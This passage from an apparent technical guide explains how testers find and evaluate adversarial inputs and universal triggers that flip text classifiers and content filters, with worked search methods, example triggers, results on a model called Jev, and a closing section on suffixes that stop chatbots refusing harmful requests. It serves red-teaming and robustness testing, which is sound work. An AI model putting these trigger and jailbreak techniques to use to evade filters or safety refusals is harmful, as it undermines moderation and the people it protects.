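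The gap was much larger for longer texts. When one sentence in a text of 15 to 19 sentences was negated, GPT-5.6 Sol gave 99 percent of the pairs a score of at least 90, while GPT-4o did so for only 16 percent. A minimum score of 90 would therefore pass nearly every negated text with GPT-5.6 Sol as the judge and reject most of them with GPT-4o. Scores also depended on the wording of the prompt. Gemma 4, an open-weight model, gave negated texts an average score of 81 with the original prompt, 91 without its descriptions of the score bands, and 64 with a stricter rubric based on equivalence. Even with the stricter rubric, Gemma put 75 percent of the texts with a swapped conjunction in the band for "completely equivalent" texts, although the difference between "and" and "or" can decide the label of a rule or an offer.

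Aksoy and colleagues recommend measuring a baseline for each model version. For a filter, the tester could take posts of the usual length and make edits that are known to change the label, such as changing 90 to 40 in the scalper's post. A judge that passes many of these edits is useless, even if it does well on a public benchmark. Pinneri and Louizos checked the small model that filtered their paraphrases on 1,379 sentence pairs that people had rated for similarity. This is a reasonable test of general equivalence but gives little evidence about how well the model would work for a particular policy. Their examples include "Let's move on to another topic" as a paraphrase of "I cannot assist with that." The meanings aren't quite the same, but both sentences are harmless refusals, so the correct safety label is unchanged.

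It is often better to ask a judge about the task itself. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) counts an edited exam question as equivalent if the expected answer stays the same and no necessary information is missing. In the paper's checks, 99.8 percent of the edited questions met this standard, but GPT-4o both wrote and judged the paraphrases, which weakens that part of the evidence. For a filter, the equivalent is to give the judge the policy and the variant, without the seed text, and ask for the label.

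*LBA* did something similar for sentiment and news topics, using GPT-4o to label the variants. On film reviews, GPT-4o gave the original label to 66.2 percent of *LBA*'s variants on MR and 91.9 percent on IMDB, close to the human volunteers' 70.4 and 90.6 percent. The comparison is rough because the variants came from searches with different query budgets, and similar averages don't show that the model and the people agreed on individual texts.

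A model judge may share the filter's weaknesses, especially if both come from the same model family. If it does, some of the texts the search selects for fooling the filter will also mislead the judge, and it will dismiss real errors as correct verdicts. Agreement on ordinary texts wouldn't reveal this, so people should check the judge on a random sample of the flips. It is sensible to use similarity checks that take little compute during the search, a model judge on every flip, and human annotators on a sample that includes flips the judge rejected.

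### Correcting the success rate

Once the tester knows what share of the flips keep their correct label, correcting the attack success rate is simple:

valid success rate = (flips / seed texts attempted) × share of flips that keep their label

If a search finds variants that change the filter's decision on 80 of 200 seed texts, the raw success rate is 40 percent. If annotators find that 75 percent of those 80 variants still have the seed's correct label, 60 are real errors and the valid success rate is 60/200, or 30 percent. Annotators can label a random sample instead of all 80. If they label 40 and find that 30 still have the correct label, the estimate is the same but less certain. The sample has to be random, because a tester who picks the most convincing variants will overestimate the valid share.

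The corrected rate usually slightly underestimates what the search could achieve. Most searches stop at the first flip, so for the 20 seed texts whose flip was invalid, a longer search might have found a valid one. The tester can resume the search on those 20, excluding the rejected variants. With the same method, constraints and budget, the final rate should be between 30 and 40 percent.

Annotators' own mistakes also affect the estimate. Suppose there are two labels and annotators are right about a share a of texts, whether or not a program has edited them. If v is the true share of variants that keep their label, annotators will give the original label to a share s:

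s = v · a + (1 − v)(1 − a), so v = (s + a − 1) / (2a − 1)

In Dyrmishi and colleagues' survey, the share of variants that participants gave the original label (s) was 0.7186, and their accuracy on originals was 0.8878. The estimated share of variants that kept their label (v) is therefore 0.6064/0.7756, or about 0.78. By this estimate, about 22 percent of the variants had lost their label, fewer than the 28 percent that participants labeled differently. The true share may be lower still, because the estimate assumes that participants were as accurate on variants as on originals, which is doubtful given that they found the variants less clear.

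The correction can change the order of results as well as their size. With the smallest query budgets, *LBA* flipped BERT's label on 90.7 percent of the MR reviews and 87.3 percent of the longer IMDB reviews. Multiplying each rate by the share of variants to which GPT-4o gave the original label reduces them to about 60 percent for MR and 80 percent for IMDB, which reverses their order. The correction also separates HLA, an older hard-label method, from *LBA*. Both have the same raw rate on IMDB, but GPT-4o gave the original label to only 61.0 percent of HLA's variants, so HLA's valid rate is about 53 percent.

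## How universal triggers are found

Every search described so far has to start again for each new text. A universal trigger is a fixed token sequence that flips the classifier's prediction on many inputs when added to them. *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP* (Wallace, Feng and colleagues, 2019) sets out the method that most later work on text builds on, and gives two reasons to care about triggers. First, anyone who has a trigger can use it without querying the classifier. Second, a trigger reveals more about the classifier than a single variant does, because words that work on hundreds of texts must exploit a general pattern rather than an oddity of one text.

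### The objective

Suppose a tester wants a short sequence that makes the ticket forum's filter label scalping posts "allowed". Write t for the sequence, X for a set of posts that all break the rule, ỹ for the wrong label the tester is aiming at, and f(t; x) for the classifier's output when t stands in front of post x. The search looks for the t that minimizes the average loss:

t* = argmin over t of (1/|X|) · Σ L(ỹ, f(t; x)), summed over all x in X

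For a classifier, the loss L is usually the negative natural logarithm of the score for ỹ. If ỹ is "allowed", the loss is 0.05 when that label scores 0.95 and 3.0 when it scores 0.05.

The tester wants to flip as many posts as possible, and the average loss only approximates that goal. Suppose there are three posts and two candidate sequences. One candidate gives "allowed" scores of 0.95, 0.95 and 0.05, which flips two posts at an average loss of 1.03. The other gives 0.45 on all three, which flips none at an average loss of 0.80, so the search selects it. Searches use the loss anyway because it reflects small improvements, whereas the number of flips may stay at zero for a long time.

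### Why one sequence can work on many texts

A toy filter, similar to the word-averaging classifier in the fastText example, shows how the same few words can flip the classification of texts that have little in common. The filter gives each word a fixed weight and flags a text if the mean weight of its words exceeds 0.1.

Take prohibited posts with a mean weight of 0.3, and add three words that each have a weight of −0.9. In a 10-word post, the original words total 3.0 and the new ones −2.7, so the mean falls to 0.3/13, or 0.023, and the filter lets the post through. In a 20-word post, the mean falls only to (6.0 − 2.7)/23, or 0.143, and the filter still flags it. In general, adding k words of weight w flips a flagged text of n words with mean weight m if

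n ≤ k · (0.1 − w) / (m − 0.1)

Three added words with a weight of −1.0 each can flip posts of up to 3 × 1.0/0.2, or 15 words, if the words in those posts have a mean weight of 0.2. Using six such words would double the limit to 30, as would halving the mean weight to 0.1. Whether a trigger works therefore depends on the post's length and the weights of its other words, but the words with the most negative weights are the best ones to add to any post.

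Early spam filters worked this way, except that they added the weights instead of averaging them. In *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters* (2005), Lowd and Meek trained two such filters on messages labeled by Hotmail users. They scaled the weights so that the median blocked message scored exactly 1 above the threshold. Any list of words with weights totaling −1 would therefore get about half of the blocked spam through. The most negative weight was −0.13 in one filter and −0.63 in the other, so such a list needed at least eight words for the first filter and two for the second.

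Finding the best words to add to a spam message was the harder part. Random dictionary words made the message look more like spam, apparently because spammers were already padding their messages with them. Words that were common in ordinary English but rare in spam worked better. With the best list for each filter, the median message needed 112 added words to pass one filter and 149 to pass the other. When the attacker could send test queries to the filter, 30 words were enough for either one.

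This approach fails if no word can lower the score. *Non-Negative Networks Against Adversarial Attacks* (2018) applies that idea to spam filtering by ruling out negative weights. This protects a filter that adds up its weights but not the toy filter, which averages them, because neutral padding can still lower the average.

In modern classifiers, the effect of an added word depends on the words around it, so a universal trigger exists only if some sequence pushes the score in the same direction on most texts. Researchers have studied why this happens mainly in image classifiers, where a single faint pattern can change the label of most pictures. *A Survey on Universal Adversarial Attack* (Zhang, Benz and colleagues, 2021) describes two kinds of explanation. The geometric kind is that the boundary between labels lies in a similar direction for most images, so one step crosses it for all of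 them. The other is that the pattern contains features of the target label strong enough to dominate, and the image acts like background noise. The toy filter fits both descriptions, since its three added words always pull the mean the same way and outweigh everything else in a short post.

### Searching with gradients

Wallace and colleagues assume white-box access, so their search can use the gradient of the loss. It works on the embeddings into which a neural classifier first turns its tokens, and runs as follows:

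1. Choose a length and fill every position with a neutral word. For film reviews, the starting sequence was "the the the".
2. Put the sequence in front of each text in a batch, such as a set of positive reviews, and compute the average loss for the wrong label.
3. Compute the gradient of that loss with respect to the embedding of each trigger token.
4. At the first position, use the gradient to estimate how much each word in the vocabulary would change the loss, and keep the most promising candidates.
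5. Try those candidates in the actual classifier, keep the best one or the best few, and move on to the next position.
6. After the last position, repeat with another batch until the trigger settles.

The estimate in step 4 comes from HotFlip, an earlier method for changing single texts. With e_i for the current embedding at position i, e' for the embedding of a possible replacement and V for the set of all embeddings in the vocabulary, the best replacement by this estimate is

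argmin over e' in V of (e' − e_i)ᵀ ∇L

where ∇L is the gradient with respect to e_i, averaged over the batch. The product multiplies each component of the change in the embedding by the matching component of the gradient and adds up the results.

This example uses embeddings with two components, though real ones have hundreds. Suppose "the" has the embedding (0.2, 0.1) and the gradient is (2, −1). A word at (0.1, 0.4) changes the embedding by (−0.1, 0.3), so the estimated change in the loss is −0.2 − 0.3 = −0.5. For a word at (0.5, 0.2), the estimate is 0.6 − 0.1 = +0.5. The search would keep only the first word.

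This estimate is called first-order because it treats the loss as a straight line, which is accurate only near the current embedding. Most words are some distance away, so the top-ranked word is often not the best one, and step 5 corrects for this. Wallace and colleagues found that trying more candidates per position greatly improved the results, and they tried 20 for film reviews. Beam search made little or no difference in classification but helped a lot in question answering.

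With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, testing every word at one position would take 10,000 runs over the batch. The gradient search needs one run to get the gradient, some quick arithmetic, and 20 runs to test the candidates.

Some classifiers need small changes to the method. ELMo, a 2018 language model, computes a different vector for the same word in each context. It has no fixed list of word embeddings to search, so Wallace and colleagues searched over characters instead. Models that split words into pieces may split a finished trigger differently from how the search assembled it, so the program has to convert the trigger to text and split it again after each replacement.

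### The film-review results

The 2019 results are dated because the main target was an LSTM, an older type of network than BERT. The texts were single sentences from film reviews. Wallace and colleagues barred words on a standard list of sentiment terms to avoid trivial solutions, such as adding "amazing" to a negative review.

Adding the words "zoning tapping fiennes" to the start of every positive review cut the classifier's accuracy on those reviews from 86.2 to 29.1 percent, even though the words are unrelated to whether a film is good. A different three-word trigger cut accuracy on negative reviews from 86.6 to 23.6 percent.

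Longer triggers did more damage, but with diminishing returns. The first word lowered accuracy on positive reviews by about 40 points, to 46 percent. The next two words lowered it by about 17 more points, and the seven after that by about 16, to 13 percent. A single made-up word of four characters did somewhat less damage to the ELMo classifier, lowering its accuracy on positive reviews from 89.1 to 51.5 percent.

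Wallace and colleagues restarted the search from different sequences and reached similar final losses. They took this to mean that a classifier has several effective triggers. Blocking the one that a search returns would probably not stop the others.

More recently, Soor, Ghosh and Sur (2025), in *Universal Adversarial Suffixes Using Calibrated Gumbel–Softmax Relaxation*, use gradients to search for trigger suffixes that work against language models used as classifiers. These models choose a label by scoring the words that name it.

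### Length and position in contract clauses

*Attack on Unfair ToS Clause Detection* (Xu, Broda and colleagues, 2022) applied Wallace and colleagues' search to a more recent model and a task closer to content filtering. The classifier was a version of BERT for legal text, trained to find unfair clauses in the terms of service of online platforms. A company that wanted to keep such a clause would have a motive to disguise it. Xu and colleagues searched for triggers that make unfair clauses pass as fair, varying the trigger's length and its position in the clause. They ran each search twice, once with any token allowed and once without word fragments and special markers.

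The table shows the classifier's accuracy on unfair clauses. Without a trigger, it was 80.1 percent.

| Length | Tokens allowed | Beginning | Middle | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Any | 56.7% | 59.9% | 60.2% |
| 3 | No fragments | 58.4% | 60.8% | 62.9% |
| 5 | Any | 31.4% | 43.6% | 43.1% |
| 5 | No fragments | 37.1% | 46.6% | 48.1% |
| 8 | Any | 12.8% | 16.9% | 19.2% |
| 8 | No fragments | 13.9% | 19.7% | 22.6% |

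Trigger length had the largest effect. Going from three tokens to eight lowered the classifier's score by about another 40 points, wherever the trigger went. Triggers always worked best at the beginning of the text, where they lowered the score by 3 to 12 points more than at the end. Xu and colleagues suggest that the model may give more weight to the start of a text, but they didn't test this. Each cell also comes from a separate search that produced its own trigger, so some of the gap between positions could be luck. To isolate the effect of position, a tester would have to try the same trigger in each position.

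The paper gives a baseline of 80.1 percent for both accuracy on unfair clauses and the F1 score, which combines precision and recall. The two would rarely be identical, but the drops are so large that this small problem hardly affects the conclusion.

Triggers also worked in the other direction. Adding eight words at the beginning lowered the figure for fair clauses from 97.7 to 9.0 percent. The equivalent for a content filter would be a phrase that gets almost any harmless post flagged.

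### Triggers that change the correct label

The objective ignores the correct label, so the search will make the text itself negative if that is the easiest way to get a "negative" prediction. This is why Wallace and colleagues needed their list of barred words.

In *Generating Label Cohesive and Well-Formed Adversarial Claims*, Atanasova, Wright and Augenstein (2020) searched for single words that would change a classifier's answer when placed in front of a claim. The classifier decides whether a piece of evidence supports the claim, refutes it or does neither. For claims that the evidence supported, its F1 score fell from 0.938 to 0.060 on average over the ten best triggers. But many of the strongest triggers were words like "nobody" and "neither", which can turn a true claim into a false one, making "refuted" the right answer.

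Atanasova and colleagues then added a second term to the objective, which rewards triggers that keep the claim similar to the original, as measured by a separate model. Across all six directions of change, the number of negations among the 18 best triggers fell from eight to one. The attack also weakened, with the F1 score on supported claims falling only to 0.702. This may be partly because the extra constraint ruled out good triggers as well as bad ones, but they think the original triggers worked partly because they reversed the claim's meaning.

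A list of barred words is simpler and works well when the policy depends on a few recognizable terms. For the ticket forum, the tester would have to bar at least prices, negations and phrases such as "face value". The list would still allow the earlier insertion "Reported this ad today", because each word is harmless on its own.

### Triggers that read naturally

Gradient searches tend to return nonsense because they select words only by their effect on the loss. Song, Yu and colleagues (2020) point out in *Universal Adversarial Attacks with Natural Triggers for Text Classification* that simple checks can catch such triggers. For example, the words in the trigger "zoning tapping fiennes" had an average frequency of 14 in the film-review data, compared with 6,700 for words in ordinary reviews.

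Song and colleagues searched the inputs of a text generator instead of the vocabulary. The generator turns a list of random numbers into a short text. The search puts that text in front of the reviews, computes how the classifier's loss depends on the numbers, and adjusts them to make the classifier do worse. A limit on how far the numbers can move from their starting values keeps the output close to normal English. Song and colleagues ran the search from 256 starting points and ranked the results by a combination of the classifier's accuracy and the language model GPT-2's loss, which is lower for more fluent text.

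One of the eight-word results was "the accident forced the empty windows shut down". Placed in front of positive reviews, it lowered the accuracy of an LSTM classifier from 89.0 to 27.0 percent, while a trigger from Wallace and colleagues' search lowered it to 15.5 percent. On negative reviews, a natural trigger lowered accuracy from 82.6 to 8.6 percent, and one from Wallace and colleagues' search lowered it to 2.9 percent. Natural triggers would be expected to be somewhat weaker, since fluent phrases are a small part of all possible sequences.

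Crowd workers found the new triggers more natural than the older ones, but less natural than unaltered text. When they saw two triggers side by side, they chose the new one as more natural 78 percent of the time, and 61 percent when the triggers were shown with their reviews. When they judged texts one at a time, they called 44 percent of those with the new triggers natural, compared with 23 percent for the older triggers and 83 percent for unaltered text.

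A simpler approach is to filter the candidates. In *Universal Adversarial Triggers*, Arockiaraj, Feng and colleagues (2026) keep Wallace and colleagues' search but accept only candidates that follow common patterns of three parts of speech, such as adverb, adjective, noun. They also penalize sequences to which GPT-2 assigns low probability. They report that accuracy on positive reviews fell from 91 percent to as low as 4 percent.

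That figure shows very little about the classifier's weaknesses, because one of the triggers was "irredeemably disgusting garbage". A reader who saw that before a favorable review might call the whole text negative, or at least be unsure. Even "bad bad bad", which needed no search, lowered accuracy to 38 percent. Song and colleagues' phrase about the windows is much better evidence of an error, because it has nothing to do with the film.

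The easiest way to make triggers look more natural is to leave out word fragments, as Xu and colleagues did. This weakened the triggers by 1 to 6 points. They then asked 19 people to pick the altered sentence out of four. Participants were on average 21 percent more accurate and 19 percent faster when the search had allowed any token. The exact figures are unreliable with so few participants, but a stray fragment such as "##purchased" does stand out in a contract.

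### Searching without gradients

A tester with black-box access can't compute the target classifier's gradient. They can instead run the gradient search on a surrogate model they control, then try the resulting trigger on the target. The search uses none of the query budget, but it succeeds only if the trigger transfers to the target, which is uncertain.

Wallace and colleagues searched for trigger words against classifiers that decide whether one sentence follows from another. They averaged the gradients of two models with different designs to find the words, then tested them on a third model that was not used in the search. On sentence pairs where the correct answer was "yes", the five best trigger words lowered the third model's accuracy by an average of 90 points, slightly more than the drop for the two models used in the search. However, those words included "nobody" and "never", which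 may have changed the correct answer for many of the pairs.

The results for film reviews are less consistent. Natural triggers that Song and colleagues found on their LSTM classifier lowered a BERT classifier's accuracy by 14 points on positive reviews and 51 on negative ones. Finding triggers on a surrogate may not require real texts. *MINIMAL* (2021) uses examples generated from the model itself instead of a dataset, and the resulting triggers cut the accuracy of a second sentiment classifier by more than 50 percent. For edits to single texts, Becker and colleagues found that using a surrogate hate-speech detector was less effective than attacking the target directly, and the same may well be true of triggers.

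The alternative is to query the target. A search proposes a sequence, adds it to every text in a batch, averages the target's scores for the wrong label, and keeps the sequence if the average has risen. Any method that needs only a score for each candidate can work this way, including the genetic search described earlier. *FlipJev* (Liu, Wang and Xiao, 2026), for example, scores each candidate on ten training documents.

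Searching for a universal trigger takes far more queries than changing one text, because every candidate takes one query per text in the batch. Testing 1,000 candidates on 50 texts takes 50,000 queries. A smaller batch needs fewer queries but makes it more likely that the best sequence works only on those texts. With hard-label access, the attacker can only count flipped labels instead of averaging scores, and that count may stay at zero for every early candidate. Lowd and Meek avoided this problem by first constructing a message that their spam filter only just blocked. Adding a single good word was then usually enough to change the verdict, so one query could test one word.

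How much the gradient adds to such a search is unclear. Arockiaraj and colleagues also sampled triggers at random and kept those with the best loss. This lowered accuracy to 11 percent on positive reviews and 20 percent on negative ones, while the gradient search lowered it to 9 percent on both. But the triggers could include openly positive and negative words, which are easy to find by chance. Random sampling would probably do much worse if the tester barred them.

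Someone who has the training data can also look for triggers without running the classifier at all. The usual measure of how strongly a word goes with a label is pointwise mutual information:

PMI(word, label) = log [ p(word, label) / (p(word) · p(label)) ]

Ranking words by pointwise mutual information (PMI) works poorly when one label dominates. About 90 percent of the clauses in Xu and colleagues' data are fair, so any word that appears only in fair clauses gets a PMI of log(1/0.9), or about 0.11, however often it appears. They therefore also used local mutual information, which gives more weight to frequent words. The eight words it ranked highest for "fair" were ordinary words such as "information", "payment" and "provide". Adding them to unfair clauses lowered accuracy from 80 to around 60 percent, while adding the eight words with the highest PMI lowered it only to about 76 percent.

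A gradient search with eight tokens was far more effective, so word counts explain only part of the weakness. But the people who maintain a filter usually have its training data, so they can compute a list from word counts in minutes, without any queries. The list gives them sensible words to try before running a search.

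## How a universal trigger is judged

A trigger search always returns the best sequence it tried, even if none works well. To judge that sequence, the tester has to stop searching and try it on new texts, alongside controls that might produce the same flips for a less interesting reason. *FlipJev* (October 2026) is a useful example because Liu and colleagues ran most of these controls and reported them in detail.

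### FlipJev and its target

Their target was Jev, a commercial typed decision model that TypeSafe released in September 2026. *Typed Decision Models* (Tang and Zheng, 2026) defines such a model as one that takes a text and one or more questions, each with a fixed set of answers, and returns a probability for every answer without writing any text. The developer supplies the questions with each request, so the ticket forum could ask whether a post offers a ticket above face value, and a newspaper could ask the same model whether an article is about sports. Laya, the model in Khan and T's tests of long inputs, is an open typed decision model.

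These models are fast and cheap enough to make large searches practical. Deußer, Sparrenberg and Sifa (2026), in *Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev*, sent Jev 346,009 requests for less than 10 dollars. In *FlipJev*, a 2,000-query search on an email took about two minutes.

Liu and colleagues asked Jev one yes-or-no question about the documents in each of nine public datasets. They kept only documents for which "yes" was correct and Jev gave it a probability of at least 0.8. For each dataset, an evolutionary search started from a short handwritten trigger and edited it a few words at a time. It scored each version by appending it to ten training documents and averaging the probability Jev gave to "no". A trigger could have at most 32 tokens, and the search could try at most 5,000 versions, which took about 50,000 queries.

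They then added each trigger to documents not used in the search, 30 from each dataset except one, which had 24. The triggers flipped the classification of 114 of these 264 documents, or 43 percent. The table also shows the results of a separate search on each of 20 other documents.

| Dataset | Question: is it about... | One trigger for all | Separate searches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patent abstracts | chemistry or metallurgy | 67% | 30% |
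| DBpedia (encyclopedia) | a company | 63% | 5% |
| TREC (short questions) | a person or people | 57% | 65% |
| European court decisions | torture or inhuman treatment | 57% | 15% |
| Full scientific papers | computer science | 50% | 5% |
| 20 Newsgroups (forum posts) | space or astronomy | 42% | 55% |
| Yahoo! Answers | sports | 33% | 45% |
| AG News | sports | 10% | 30% |
| Abstracts of papers | computer science | 10% | 40% |

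On four datasets, one fixed text beat a search tailored to each document, probably because each separate search had only 2,000 queries. On DBpedia, 19 of the 20 separate searches failed, although a single trigger flipped most of the held-out documents. Those 19 failures are probably due more to the limits of the search than to Jev's robustness.

Liu and colleagues also tried text that told Jev which answer to give, or that forged an answer from Jev. None of 10,240 paired tests on emails produced a flip, so a fixed list of known tricks would have missed the problem.

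### Held-out inputs

A search that tries thousands of sequences on a few texts will find some that work by luck. Suppose every sequence has a 10 percent chance of flipping any given text, and the search tries 5,000 of them on ten training texts. About eight of the sequences will flip at least half of the ten. The search will return one of these, although it would flip only a tenth of other texts. Testing the trigger on held-out texts will reveal this, provided that the tester doesn't then use those texts to choose a different trigger.

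The 43 percent figure applies only to documents like those in the test, which all had the correct answer "yes" and which Jev classified with high confidence. In a filter that checks whether a post breaks a rule, these flips would be missed violations, and a tester would need a second search for false alarms.

Liu and colleagues give a 95 percent interval of 37 to 49 percent, calculated as if the 264 documents were independent. But all the documents in a dataset share one trigger, and the rates for the datasets ranged from 10 to 67 percent. Treating the nine datasets as the sample instead gives an interval of roughly 27 to 60 percent, which is a better guide to the average rate on other datasets of this kind.

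### Unchanged correct labels

To keep the trigger from changing the correct answer, Liu and colleagues barred words that name the subject of the question, such as "team" and "league" for sports. A report on a football match is still about sports with a dozen unrelated words at the end, so for most of these datasets the changed predictions are clearly errors. This is least clear for TREC, whose texts are single questions of about 15 tokens. A 12-token trigger nearly doubles the length of such a text, and a reader might reasonably wonder which part to judge.

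They also ran the search on film reviews, where the trigger flipped 13 of 30 held-out texts. They rightly left this result out of their totals because added words can change a review's sentiment. The same reasoning applies to many content filters. Under a rule like the ticket forum's, a list of barred words can't ensure that the correct label stays the same either, so people have to label a sample of the texts with the trigger added.

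Even when a trigger is embedded in fluent text, people still need to label the result. Atanasova and colleagues had GPT-2 generate new claims that contained their trigger words, each meant to have a particular correct label. When people annotated the claims, the F1 score for the intended label was only 0.59. The score rose from 0.57 to 0.61 with triggers that the search had chosen to preserve meaning.

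### Neutral text, the starting text and altered versions

The other controls test which features of the trigger cause the flips. Liu and colleagues tried the following additions on the same held-out documents. The rates come from a second round of queries, except the rate for the neutral note, which comes from the first.

| Text added | Documents flipped | What a high rate would have meant |
|---|---|---|
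| The trigger | 46% | |
| Nothing | 0% | Jev already gets these documents wrong |
| A short neutral note | 0% | Almost any addition works |
| The search's starting text | 0% | The search contributed little |
| The trigger with its words shuffled | 0% | The order of the words doesn't matter |
| Only the word that names an answer | 0% | One word is enough |
| The trigger without that word | 0% | The word is unnecessary |
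| The trigger with that word reversed | 3% | It doesn't matter which answer the word names |
| The trigger without another recurring word | 4% | That word is padding |

The shuffled triggers rule out an effect of length because they are about as long as the originals, but the neutral note doesn't, since it had only four words and the triggers had 10 to 27 tokens. The reversed word still flipped 8 of 30 documents on TREC but none elsewhere. TREC texts are short, so some of the effect there may come from adding text.

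Most of a trigger's effect may come from the starting text, which a person wrote, rather than from the search. Liu and colleagues chose their starting text because it had done best in earlier searches on emails. On a tenth dataset, made up of emails, that text alone flipped 2 of 30 held-out texts, compared with 14 for the finished trigger. The tester can also compare the trigger with a simple word list. When Arockiaraj and colleagues put three of the most frequent words in negative film reviews in front of positive ones, accuracy fell to 38 percent. A search that lowered accuracy no further would have been no more effective than counting words.

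Liu and colleagues tested one shuffled version of each trigger, which is probably too few. Wallace and colleagues shuffled their triggers into ten orders for a model that answers questions about a paragraph. One trigger succeeded 39.4 percent of the time in its original order and 21.2 percent on average when shuffled, but the best of the ten orders reached 38.0 percent. The order therefore affected the success rate, but more than one order worked. They also moved the triggers from the start of the paragraph to the end, which reduced the success rate for three types of question and raised it for a fourth.

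A control can also test a specific explanation, such as that Jev might have been following the trigger as an instruction. To test this, Liu and colleagues added a warning to the developer's question, telling Jev to ignore any instructions in the document. The triggers flipped 155 of the 264 documents with the warning and 122 without it. On four datasets, the warning reduced the flips from 42 to 7. On the other five, nearly every document flipped with the warning, apparently because it happened to contain words that the triggers depended on. Jev seems to have been responding to a pattern of words rather than following an instruction.

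### Repeated queries

Jev can return slightly different probabilities for identical requests. Tang and Zheng cite a study in which 4 of 510 labels changed on an exact repeat. This variation seldom matters for ordinary texts, which are mostly far from the threshold, but it matters much more for texts with a trigger, because the search has pushed their scores toward the threshold. With the trigger in place, the average probability of "no" ranged from 0.36 to 0.55 across the nine datasets.

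For attacked emails, Liu and colleagues measured a standard deviation of 0.03 to 0.04 in the probability of "no" between identical requests. If the deviation is 0.04 and the true probability is 0.46, about one query in six will come out above 0.5. A search that makes thousands of queries and stops at the first flip will therefore often stop at a flip caused by noise. If the same query is repeated ten times, the chance that at least six results come out above 0.5 is only about 1 in 500.

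*FlipJev* repeated its queries at two stages. During the search, a version that crossed the threshold had to do so again in at least two of three further queries. After the search, a held-out document counted as flipped only if it flipped in most of ten queries. The first check removed many accidental flips, but the second was still necessary. In the separate searches, only 50 of the 58 flips that passed the first check recurred in at least six of ten new queries.

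Repeating a request matters less when the model runs on the tester's own computer. Delaunay (2026), in *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?*, ran seven open typed decision models locally, and each always gave the same output for the same input. But some models' answers depended on what else was in the request. Asking two questions together instead of separately changed 15 percent of one model's answers to multiple-choice questions. Liu and colleagues sent four questions with every document, so their triggers are worth checking with one question at a time. Testers should generally format requests the way the real application does.

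### Triggers and shortcuts in training data

A trigger that passes these tests must exploit a general pattern the classifier has learned, and testers can sometimes trace that pattern to the training data. One clear case is in natural language inference, the task of judging whether one sentence implies another. Wallace and colleagues added "nobody" to the start of the second sentence in pairs from SNLI, a standard dataset. On pairs where the first sentence originally implied the second, the accuracy of three models fell from about 90 percent to 0.5 percent or less. One of the models labeled 99.4 percent of these pairs as contradictions.

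The cause lies in how people made the dataset. Crowd workers read a sentence and wrote others that it implied, contradicted or left open. Many used the same few tricks. For example, an easy way to contradict a sentence is to write that nobody is there or that the person is asleep, which rules out almost any activity. *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2018) reports that such clues were enough to classify about two thirds of SNLI correctly, compared with about one third for guessing among the three labels. A model trained on these pairs can do well by learning to associate "nobody" with "contradiction", without comparing the two sentences.

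Wallace and colleagues checked this explanation by ranking every word in the dataset by its pointwise mutual information with each label. "Nobody" ranked first for "contradiction", and all ten trigger words they list for that label were in the top 3 percent. They also tried highly ranked words from the list as triggers, without any search. One of these, "tv", cut one model's accuracy on implied pairs to 1.5 percent.

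Triggers meant to produce the label "implies" mostly failed. Wallace and colleagues suspect that the models choose this label when the two sentences share many words. A fixed trigger can't exploit this pattern, because the shared words are different in every pair.

The flips caused by "nobody" are less clearly errors. Suppose the first sentence is "A man is playing a guitar on stage" and the second is "A man is playing music". With the trigger, the second becomes "nobody A man is playing music". Someone who ignores the stray word will say that the first sentence still implies the second, but someone who reads it as a clumsy negation will call the pair a contradiction, in which case the model is right. The accuracy figures are based on the first reading throughout, so they probably overstate the number of errors, and only human labels could show by how much.

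The result for "tv" is better evidence. "Tv A man is playing music" is just as ungrammatical, but it doesn't deny anything, so it is hard to see how the correct label could be "contradiction". The word probably became associated with that label because workers wrote that people were watching TV instead of doing whatever the first sentence described. Other triggers fall in between. "Sad" changed the predicted label of most implied pairs to "open", which may be correct, since the first sentence doesn't mention whether anyone is sad.

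Larger models seem to avoid some shortcuts of this kind. Delaunay tested typed decision models on sentence pairs in which the second sentence appears word for word inside the first but doesn't follow from it. For example, "If the singer slept, the crowd left" does not imply "The singer slept". The two smallest models, both with fewer than a billion parameters, got only 16 to 21 percent of these pairs right. None of the models with 3 billion parameters or more had this problem. But a model that avoids this known shortcut may still rely on unknown ones. Liu and colleagues compare Jev's sensitivity to a few surface words with these older shortcuts, but TypeSafe hasn't published Jev's training data, so outsiders can't trace the sensitivity to its source.

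### Transfer to other tasks and models

Anyone who claims that a trigger transfers has to specify both the tasks and the models. Liu and colleagues tried each of their nine triggers on the other eight datasets, which makes 72 pairs. On average, a trigger flipped 18 percent of the documents in a dataset it wasn't made for, but the rate varied widely. It reached 50 percent in 11 pairs and was below 20 percent in 51.

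One trigger, found on full scientific papers, flipped between 90 and 100 percent of the documents in five other datasets. It accounts for more than a third of the flips in the transfer test, and without it the average flip rate drops to about 13 percent or less. But it flipped only half of the held-out papers in its own dataset. Those papers are the longest texts in the study, at about 2,800 tokens, so a trigger that works on them may easily flip a shorter text. But length can't be the whole explanation, because Yahoo! Answers and TREC also have short texts and aren't among the five.

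The transfer results also change how the two lowest figures in the first table should be interpreted. The triggers found on AG News and on the abstracts of papers flipped only 10 percent of the documents in their own datasets because the searches failed to find a good trigger, not because Jev is fairly robust on those tasks. Both datasets are among the five where the trigger from full papers flipped nearly every document.

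Even a small change in how the developer asks the question can stop a trigger from working. On five of the datasets, Liu and colleagues' triggers left the answer correct for all 150 held-out documents when the question offered two named options instead of asking whether a statement was true. New searches against the two-option form on two of these datasets found different triggers, which flipped 22 of 60 documents in that form but only 2 of 60 in the original form. The question's wording may also matter, since *TypedBench* (Sharma, Duncan and colleagues, 2026) found that a hosted typed decision model was sensitive to wording even without an attack. A tester should therefore record the exact question along with the trigger.

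All of these results are for one model. The best evidence on transfer between models comes from chatbots, where researchers have looked for sequences that stop a model from refusing harmful requests. Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, tested such triggers on 13 open models and found that transfer was inconsistent, sometimes failing even between two sizes of the same model, although earlier work had suggested that it was widespread. They subtracted the success rate without the trigger from the rate with it, to avoid counting requests the model would have answered anyway. Repeated searches on the same models also gave very different results, so they ask researchers to report how many searches they ran.

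Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, studied what predicts whether a trigger transfers from one request to another. Similarity in meaning between the two requests explained less than 5 percent of the variation in success. Two measurements of the model's internal state were better predictors: how strongly the request alone activated a pattern associated with refusal, and how far the trigger pushed the model away from that pattern.

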